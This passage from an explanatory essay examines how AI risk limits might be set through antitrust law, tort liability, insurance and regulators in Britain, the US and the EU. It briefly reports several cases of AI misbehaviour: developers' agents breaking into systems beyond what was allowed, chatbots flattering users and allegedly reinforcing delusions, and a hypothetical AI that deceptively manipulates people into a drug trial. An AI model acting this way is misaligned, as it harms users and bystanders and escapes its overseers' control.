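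Giving every developer a veto would create the opposite problem. If each of five developers had a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous, there would be a 41% chance that at least one blocked a helpful product. The curse matters less when a product harms only the customers of the company that sells it, because one careless release does not expose everyone. It matters most for models that can attack strangers and for open models, which nobody can recall.

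### The antitrust suit

Developers could escape both the prisoner's dilemma and the unilateralist's curse by agreeing on how fast to go, but in the United States such an agreement may be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or innovation. An existing law gives some joint research partial protection. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warned that fear of antitrust action might deter developers from cooperating even when cooperation was clearly beneficial.

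Amodei anticipated the difficulty and, in his September essay, asked the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

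Six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They claim that the four companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this makes subscriptions less valuable, and they hope to represent subscribers across the country. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, adds that the plaintiffs cite the employees' July letter as a sign that coordination had begun months earlier.

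The plaintiffs object to competitors who "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", not to a company slowing down for safety by itself. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, from a society that had forbidden its members to compete on price because, it argued, cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court held that an association could not justify restraining competition by claiming that competition itself was unsafe. That case concerned prices, and courts might be more willing to accept an agreement on common safety tests than one on the pace of research. The companies could also argue that praising an essay on the same day is not an agreement.

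No court appears to have decided any of this yet. Koenig (2026) reports in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* that SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and take its dispute to private arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October. On 16 November, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that a judge had refused to let the company separate itself. That ruling was procedural and did not decide whether the alleged agreement broke the law.

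Congress could remove the obstacle by passing an antitrust exemption, but PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes resistance from lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies, who suspect that it would strengthen the largest developers. Their fear is reasonable, because competitors allowed to discuss how fast to improve their products could use the same meetings to protect their profits, and outsiders would struggle to tell which they were doing.

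In November, four nonprofit groups made the opposite demand, asking a California state court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or releasing new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. A developer that stopped on its own would give neither group of plaintiffs much to complain about, but it would bear the whole commercial cost while its rivals carried on.

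## Leaving the decision to customers and courts

A developer that slows down when its competitors don't gives up sales, so its caution may not last unless carelessness costs it more. Customers can raise that cost by buying from competitors, and courts can raise it by making the developer pay for harm. Either way, the developer still decides whether to release the product, but it has to guess how buyers and juries will react.

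### What buyers would need to know

Customers can punish only the faults they notice. Suppose a clinic's chatbot books 2,000 appointments without a serious failure. By the rule of three, the clinic can be 95% confident only that such failures occur less than about once in 667 bookings. If the chatbot exposes a patient's records once in 50,000 bookings, the clinic may not find out for years, and a rival product ten times safer would look the same.

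To choose well, the clinic would need each supplier's failure rate on work like its own, measured the same way by someone the supplier doesn't control. It would also need to hear about incidents at other customers and every update that might change how the model behaves. Finally, it would have to be able to switch suppliers, which is hard for a business that has built its software around one model.

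The economist George Akerlof, in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), used second-hand cars to explain what happens when buyers can't judge quality. Suppose that half of all chatbots are carefully made, and each is worth $30 a month to a business and costs $25 to run. The other half are carelessly made, and each is worth $15 and costs $10. A business that can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $22.50. Careful developers lose money at that price, so they leave the market or become careless, even though businesses would have paid up to $30 for a chatbot they knew was carefully made.

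Laws against deceptive advertising can help by giving buyers some reason to believe developers' claims. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly for making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states also object that some models are sycophantic, meaning they tend to flatter and agree with users, and say OpenAI used this to build dependency. If that is true, some customers were happily paying for the feature that harmed them, and competition would reward developers for making models more sycophantic.

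People can't protect themselves from someone else's use of an AI product by refusing to buy it. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Lawsuits allege that ChatGPT had confirmed his belief that she was spying on him, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Adams couldn't have protected herself by cancelling a subscription, because the user was her son. He would have had to recognize the danger to her, and if the allegations are right, ChatGPT made him less able to do so.

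A boycott by users who don't know the victims would not work much better. If a tenth of a chatbot's 500 million users left in protest at its use for fraud, the fraudsters would still be using it.

### Negligence and the Hand formula

Tort law lets people sue for harm even if they have no contract with the developer. The usual claim is negligence, which requires the victim to show that the defendant owed a duty of reasonable care, failed to take that care, and so caused the harm. In the United States, a judge usually decides whether there was a duty and a jury decides whether the defendant was careful enough, so the jury's view of acceptable risk replaces the developer's.

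The best-known test of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour in 1944 and sank with its cargo of flour. The man in charge of the barge had been ashore for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident without it (P) multiplied by the loss (L). A defendant should take the precaution if B < P × L. Hand thought keeping someone aboard during working hours was worth the expense in such a busy harbour, so the barge's owner had to bear part of the loss.

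The formula also works for the imaginary chatbot that causes 36,500 serious harms a year. Suppose each harm costs its victim $100,000. A filter that costs $400 million a year and prevents 7,300 harms would save $730 million, so the developer has to install it. A second filter that costs $1 billion and prevents another 3,650 harms would save only $365 million, so the developer doesn't have to install that one. A developer that installs only the first filter has taken reasonable care, so the other 29,200 victims a year get no compensation.

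In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that negligence law lets AI developers off too easily. If a driver hits someone, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Likewise, a court would probably ask whether a developer had carried out the standard tests and training, not whether it should have released a model that nobody fully understood. Weil expects a developer that followed standard practice to escape liability if someone got past the safeguards and ran a huge scam, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak.

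Hand himself had given courts a way to be stricter. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that their crews would have heard about if they had carried working radios. Few tugs carried them, but Hand held the owners responsible anyway, because an industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. A jury could likewise find that every AI developer tests too little. But radios were already on sale when the barges sank in 1928, whereas no reliable way to align a model is available yet.

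### Ford's $11

In a well-known example of this reasoning from the 1970s, Ford's staff calculated that preventing certain fuel fires would cost $11 a vehicle, or about $137 million for 12.5 million cars and light trucks. They estimated that the change would prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and the loss of 2,100 vehicles. At $200,000 per death, $67,000 per injury and $700 per vehicle, the benefit came to $49.5 million, so the change did not seem worth making.

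Ford wrote this calculation for the federal road safety regulator, to argue against a proposed rule. It dealt with fuel that leaks when a vehicle rolls over, not with collisions from behind, and it covered cars and light trucks across the whole American industry. The value of a life came from the regulator's own figures, and the $49.5 million was an estimate of the loss to society, not of what Ford would pay in lawsuits. Gary Schwartz (1991), in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*, showed that the popular version of the story is therefore wrong to claim that Ford used the calculation to decide it was cheaper to let people burn than to fix the fuel tank of the Pinto, a small car prone to catch fire when hit from behind.

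The calculation still shows how much the result depends on L. Valuing a life at about $690,000 instead of $200,000, with everything else unchanged, would have made the change worthwhile. Ford could not have used crash tests to find out which of those values was right.

A jury did consider the Pinto, in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* In 1972 a Pinto stalled on a Californian freeway and caught fire when a car hit it from behind. The driver, Lilly Gray, died a few days later of heart failure caused by her burns, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns. The jury learned that improvements costing $15.30 a car would have protected the tank in a collision at 34 to 38 miles per hour. It awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million,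 and an appeal court upheld that in 1981. Although the famous memo covered something else, the court found evidence that Ford's managers had known of the danger and gone ahead to save money.

Lawsuits like this may also discourage companies from estimating risk at all. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?*, Kip Viscusi (2000) found that mock jurors tended to punish a company more if it had weighed the cost of a safety measure against the lives it would save. Some safety researchers want AI developers to write down how many deaths they would accept, but a developer that did so might give plaintiffs their best evidence.

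### Defective design

A victim who sues over a defective product must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. American courts mainly use two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI*, which concerns a teenager's suicide, rely on this test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Under the second, a design is defective if its risks outweighed its benefits, and courts usually also consider whether a safer design was available. This test is close to Hand's comparison but applies to the product rather than the maker's conduct.

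A suit filed in October 2026 shows how lawyers can argue that a safer design existed. The parents of Bowen Wan, a woman with epilepsy, say that ChatGPT coached her off her medication and that she died as a result. OpenAI's published rules for its models don't let users override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text, but give its guidance on medical advice less force. "Defendants knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed," the parents say in their complaint, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. The allegations are unproven, and OpenAI says it has discontinued the model she used. A jury would also have to consider how a hard limit might harm the more than 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each week.

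None of this helps a victim if a chatbot is not legally a product. OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). But a developer that convinced a court its chatbot was not a product could still face negligence claims. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes a Californian case about social media addiction in which the judge held that platforms were not products, but the plaintiff won on negligence. In June 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict against Meta and YouTube, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*, and Meta said it expected to win on appeal.

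### Strict liability for dangerous activities

Someone who blasts rock with dynamite has to pay for the damage flying rubble causes, however careful they were. American courts apply this rule, called strict liability, to uncommon activities that remain very dangerous even when people take care. Weil wants them to apply it to building the most advanced AI systems.

Under this rule, the developer of the imaginary chatbot would still install the first filter and not the second. But it would also owe about $2.9 billion a year to the remaining 29,200 victims, so it would have to decide whether the product was worth selling. The court sets no limit on risk, so the developer decides how much to take and pays for the resulting harm. Weil thinks developers are better placed than regulators to weigh the risks and benefits because they know their systems best, and he expects liability to slow them down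 only when the likely harm is nearly as large as the benefits.

Weil's argument assumes that a developer can collect most of those benefits through its prices. If a model helps scientists find a cure, many patients who gain from it will never pay the developer, but everyone the model injures can claim damages. Strict liability could then stop a release that would do more good than harm. Courts might also doubt that AI is "uncommon" when hundreds of millions of people use it. Weil could reply that very few companies build the most advanced models, but a judge would have to agree that the relevant activity is building those models, not using AI.

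### How the AI cases stand

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed in Florida in October 2024, Megan Garcia blamed the chatbot company Character.AI, its founders and Google for the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. In May 2025 a federal judge let her claims of defective design and failure to warn go ahead. National Law Review takes the ruling to mean that the chatbot was a product with respect to its design features. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, which gives the defence lawyer's view, says the question remained open. The judge was also not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

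In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others on undisclosed terms (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*), so no jury considered the design. The previous autumn, Character.AI had stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

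In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI denies responsibility and blames any harm on Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT. In February 2026 a judge ordered the case to proceed together with eleven others. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that five of the eight cases in the original request concerned deaths. Families' claims against OpenAI were still before the San Francisco court on 1 December, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*. No court appears to have ruled yet on whether ChatGPT was defective or caused Adam's death.

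*Benavides v. Tesla* has gone furthest, and its victims were third parties. In April 2019, a driver using Tesla's Autopilot in Florida bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran through a junction at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

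In November 2026 Tesla was still asking the appeal court to throw out the verdict, arguing that the driver's recklessness, not a defect, caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support Tesla. They say that, at the least, Florida law limits punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce the total to about $172 million. Business groups argue that the verdict could stifle innovative products (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability encourages companies to invent safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both sides could be right about different products, and one verdict is too little evidence to choose between them.

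Third parties have a harder case against a chatbot's developer, because the harm usually results from somebody else's crime. Victims' families have sued OpenAI over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, and the company replied in October 2026 that a chatbot is not liable when criminals use factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In November, in suits over a mass shooting in Canada, it denied having a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about a credible threat (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). If judges accept these arguments, juries will not consider whether OpenAI took enough care.

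### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and replaces a 1985 directive that left software's status unclear. Anyone injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless, even if they did not buy the product. The maker can also be liable for defects that arise after the sale but within its control, such as those caused by an update or the lack of one.

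The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the maker refuses. When a product's technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may have to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. An American plaintiff in a case like *Raine* has no such presumption.

But the directive covers only certain kinds of damage, mainly death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. Pensioners who lost their savings to a fraudster who used a chatbot to write his messages could not claim under it, because their loss is purely financial. Free software developed outside any commercial activity is exempt. The maker also has a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the member state has removed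 that defence. It could matter a great deal for AI, since nobody can yet explain many of a model's failures.

### A $10 trillion accident

Even perfect courts could not deter a developer from risking more harm than it could pay for. Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a product would earn a company $2 billion but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, five times the gain, so the company should not release it. But a company worth $1 trillion can lose no more than that, so it expects to pay at most $1 billion and releases the product. To deter it, liability would have to put at least $2 trillion of its own money at risk.

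The company would also underinvest in safeguards. A safeguard that cost $600 million and halved the chance of the accident would save the public $5 billion in expected harm but save the company only $500 million, so the company would leave it out.

Smaller companies have even less to lose. A developer worth $50 billion would expect to pay only $50 million for taking the same risk. Character.AI's bankruptcy shows that this problem arises with real companies, although the plaintiffs in Garcia's case had also sued Google.

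### Punishing near misses

Weil proposes punishing companies for catastrophes that nearly happened. His example is an AI system that runs a drug trial and, when too few people volunteer, manipulates others into taking part. Some of them suffer serious side effects. The company can afford to compensate them, but the incident shows it was using a system that deceived people against the company's wishes, and a more capable system of that kind might have done far more damage. Weil would have the court add punitive damages for that larger risk.

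In the example above, the company would go bankrupt before paying for $9 billion of the expected harm. The table shows how large each penalty would have to be to make up that amount, depending on how common near misses are.

| Near misses for every catastrophe | Penalty needed for each near miss |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | $9 billion |
| 100 | $90 billion |
| 10 | $900 billion |
| 5 | $1.8 trillion |

If there are only ten near misses for every catastrophe, each penalty would take almost everything the company has, and if there are fewer, the method fails. Weil also says the method fails when warnings are very rare, and suggests that governments may then have to require approval before release, as they do for medicines.

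American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. If a near miss did $10 million of harm, that would allow less than $100 million, about a thousandth of the $90 billion in the second row. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Court had considered the harm that the defendant's scheme might have caused and upheld an award 526 times the compensation. But that scheme was a fraud with a limited sum at stake. A court following Weil would have to estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster, which AI researchers cannot do reliably.

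Penalties on this scale would also give developers a strong reason to hide near misses. Anthropic found its models' break-ins by searching its own records, and at least two of the three victims had not noticed anything. Fewer companies would search their records if publishing what they found could cost them $90 billion.

### Compulsory insurance

A government could instead require developers to insure themselves against harm to others. If the $50 billion developer had to buy $1 trillion of cover, a fair premium for a 1 in 1,000 risk would be about $1 billion. The developer would pay this before the release, not after an accident. The insurer would also make its own estimate of the risk. It would want to see test results and might charge less for better safeguards.

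Insurers normally set prices from past claims, and there are none for an AI catastrophe. They might guess badly or refuse cover, and refusals would give a few private companies a veto over AI products. No insurer could pay a $10 trillion claim. The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power and capped operators' liability in 1957. Weil objects to a cap for AI because it suits a system meant to compensate victims rather than prevent catastrophes. He supports compulsory insurance alongside punitive damages, but notes that regulators would first have to estimate the most harm each system could do.

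### Is existing law enough?

Jensen Huang's claim that existing liability law is enough is most convincing for harms that are fairly common, easy to trace and small enough for the developer to pay for, such as a robotaxi hitting a pedestrian. Unlike any safety framework, courts can compensate the victim. They can also make a company hand over documents and its staff testify under oath, which is how Grimshaw's jury learned what a safer Pinto would have cost. And they consider harms that a developer's own framework leaves out. OpenAI, for example, has to answer in court for a teenager's death, although its Preparedness Framework covers only disasters on a huge scale.

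Courts are slow, however. The Tesla crash happened in 2019, and the case was still on appeal more than seven years later. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model in Wan's case, from its consumer app in February 2026, before any jury had decided whether it was defective. Settlements can also prevent a court from ruling on how much risk was too much, as happened in Garcia. And legislatures can limit liability. A 2005 law protects American gun makers from most suits over crimes committed with their products, and some proposals would shield AI developers that pass an outside audit.

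Courts also struggle with harms that have many causes. Suppose fraudsters rob 100 pensioners a year in a town, and chatbots raise that to 150. Chatbots caused 50 of the losses, but the chance that a chatbot made the difference for any one pensioner is only a third. A civil court normally requires a probability of more than a half, so all 150 might lose their cases. Weil adds that nobody could sue over election interference or the spread of misinformation. State attorneys general can fill part of this gap, because they can sue over a company's conduct without tracing each victim's loss. Iowa's suit against OpenAI includes a separate claim over the company's testing of autonomous agents.

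Judges can occasionally act before harm occurs. In April 2026 a woman told a San Francisco court that her former boyfriend, just out of a mental health facility, would use ChatGPT to threaten her again. The judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked for about three weeks, until a further hearing (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). She could name the man and describe what he had already done, whereas a hospital that feared attacks by unknown users of an unreleased model would have much less evidence to give a judge.

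## Giving the decision to regulators

A court usually needs a victim before it can act, but a regulator can act on a risk that has not yet hurt anyone. What it can do depends on which of four powers the law gives it:

- setting the risk limit that a product must meet
- approving a product before release
- checking the maker's own case that the product is safe
- withdrawing a product after release.

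An agency can hold one of these four powers without the others, so two people who both want regulators to decide whether an AI model is safe enough may want quite different things. Regulators of older industries have used all four for decades.

### British risk limits and safety cases

Britain has written down how much risk of death an industry may impose on people. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, proposed figures in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1988) and applied them more widely in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). Under these figures, an industrial activity should not expose any member of the public to a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000. HSE regards a risk below 1 in 1,000,000 as "broadly acceptable" and does not usually ask for more precautions. The upper figure was a tenth of the limit for workers and about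 the same as the risk of dying in a road accident at the time, so HSE based it on risks that people already lived with rather than on anything specific to reactors.

The operator must reduce any risk between the two figures as far as is "reasonably practicable". Since *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), British courts have taken this to mean that an operator must adopt a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This test is stricter than Learned Hand's formula for negligence.

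If the serious harms in the chatbot example were deaths, each user would face a yearly risk of about 1 in 14,000. That is just inside the British limit, so a regulator using these figures would allow the chatbot but require every reasonably practicable precaution. Those precautions might include the second filter, which Hand's formula did not require because it cost $1 billion and prevented $365 million of harm. The filter costs 2.7 times its benefit, and HSE has never fixed what counts as grossly disproportionate. Its guidance does cite evidence from a public inquiry in the 1980s that an operator might have to spend twice the benefit when the risk to the public is low and ten times the benefit when it is high.

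Britain's Health and Safety Executive leaves the risk estimate to the company. After an explosion and fire on the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988, a public inquiry under Lord Cullen recommended that every operator write a safety case. In it, the operator lists the major accidents that could happen, estimates how likely they are, describes the safeguards, and argues that no further precaution is reasonably practicable. The operator cannot run the platform until the regulator accepts the case, and inspectors later check whether the platform operates as the case describes.

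This division of work addresses Mike Johnson's point that Congress knows less about AI than the people building it. People can set a risk limit of 1 in 10,000 without knowing how to build a reactor, and the operator contributes its knowledge through the safety case.

A safety case can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people compiling it assumed that an aircraft that had flown for 30 years must be safe. The people responsible for checking their work did not do so properly.

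### Drug approval

In the United States, a company cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. In 1938, after a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, Congress gave the agency the power to review new medicines before they were sold. Since 1962, the maker has also had to prove that the medicine works.

The FDA regulates a drug long before it goes on sale. A company that wants to try a drug on people must send the agency its animal data and trial plan, and the agency has 30 days to stop the trial. The company then runs trials of increasing size and submits the results, and FDA staff can reanalyse the raw data. American AI developers need no comparable permission to run a dangerous test, such as the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

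The FDA has no general risk limit. It approves a drug if the benefits outweigh the risks for a stated use, so it may accept side effects in a cancer drug that it would not accept in a headache pill. It estimates the risks and decides how much risk is acceptable in a single judgement, much as OpenAI's safety advisory group does, but FDA officials do not work for the company that wants to sell the product.

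Regulators can approve a drug without detecting all its harms. By the rule of three, a trial of 3,000 patients with no case of liver failure shows only that the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after the FDA had approved it, because a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Officials also have a reason to be too cautious, since reporters can identify the victims of a bad drug but rarely the people who died waiting for a good one.

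Approval is also slow compared with the pace of AI releases. The FDA aims to complete a standard review in about ten months. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after it first announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities.

### Self-certification and recalls

American car makers don't need government approval before selling a car. Under a 1966 law, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration writes safety standards, and each maker certifies that its own cars meet them. One standard requires a car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour to stop within 70 metres. The agency buys and tests some cars, and it can order a recall if a car fails a standard or has a dangerous defect. The maker must then fix the fault for free.

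This is much faster than drug approval, but a certificate covers only what the standards cover. In December 2023, after an investigation by the agency, Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla had been able to certify the cars truthfully because no federal standard covered driver attentiveness. The recall came more than four years after the crash that killed Naibel Benavides Leon.

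Tesla made the repair with a software update. An AI developer could correct or withdraw a model on its own servers just as quickly, though not an open model that people had already downloaded.

### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

For high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, the EU chose a system similar to the American one for cars. Most providers will assess their own systems against the requirements, including that residual risk be "acceptable", and declare that they comply. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed these rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

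The rules for general-purpose models already apply. Developers of the most advanced ones must deal with large-scale dangers, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Developers usually comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

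In Measure 4.1, the EU's final *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) tells developers to "describe and justify" how they will determine whether a model's risks are acceptable, rather than setting a limit itself. For the main risks, the developer must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, so it has to describe in advance a danger worse than the present one. The developer must then explain why its use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable, and add a safety margin. Under Measure 4.2, it may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it has found the risks acceptable.

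The developer therefore writes the limit, applies it, and defends the result. It must also estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but can do so with a word such as "moderate".

A comparison of company frameworks by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, includes an example of a limit that a developer chose for itself. In August 2025, xAI decided that its model's rate of dishonesty should be less than 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether models lie. This limit is measurable, but a model could be dishonest in 49% of cases and still meet it.

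CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sees an advantage in making developers set their criteria in advance, because developers then can't adjust them to suit a particular release. This is better than letting a company state no limit. But a developer can still loosen its criteria openly, because the Code lets it update its framework as long as it records what it changed and why.

By the time the model goes on the market, the developer must also send the Commission's AI Office a report justifying its decision. If the office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the full report can follow up to 15 working days later, as long as an interim version contains the justification. Officials can check the justification, but the developer does not have to wait for their answer. Usefully, the report must state the conditions under which its justification would fail, so officials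 can later check whether any of them has occurred.

### What the Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. Under Article 92 of the Act, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to it, including its source code. Under Article 93, it may ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

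The AI Office sent its first formal questions to developers within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. Some of the questions concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. If the answers are inadequate, the office can then evaluate the model.

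On 11 September, after a journalist asked about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a European Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission is also building secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on developers' own information, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The Commission does not appear to have ordered any model off the market yet.

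### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

The two best-known American state laws on advanced AI rely mostly on disclosure. Their strictest duties apply to companies that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes |
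| Published report on each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident to the state | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Official with power to stop a release | None | None |

In California, the framework has to explain how the developer decides that a model could be catastrophically dangerous and what it does in response. By the time it releases a new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It also has to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from its own use of its models, which a law concerned only with releases would not cover. The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own framework.

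The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. This definition covers severity but not probability, so a developer that accepts a 1 in 100 chance of such an incident and one that accepts a 1 in 1,000,000 chance can both comply, provided that each describes its method and follows it.

New York came closer to setting a limit. A bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state would have had to argue in court about what was unreasonable, but the developer would not have had the final say. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the text close to California's, and lawmakers dropped the ban, but the final version creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee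 developers.

### Plans in Washington

No federal law appears to require AI developers to show the government a model before releasing it. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the Trump administration was considering a review of new models, possibly under intelligence officials, but that a bad result would not necessarily have blocked a release. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI under voluntary agreements. The White House accord that technology companies signed in September is also voluntary.

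A bill in the US House on the most powerful models resembles the state laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would require large developers to disclose the risks they had assessed before releasing a model. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In July, the safety rules became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which was still waiting for a committee hearing in mid-September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that it would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal ones. By 1 December, Trahan was rewriting the bill, possibly without Obernolte's support, to let stricter state laws survive, according to *November 2026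 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

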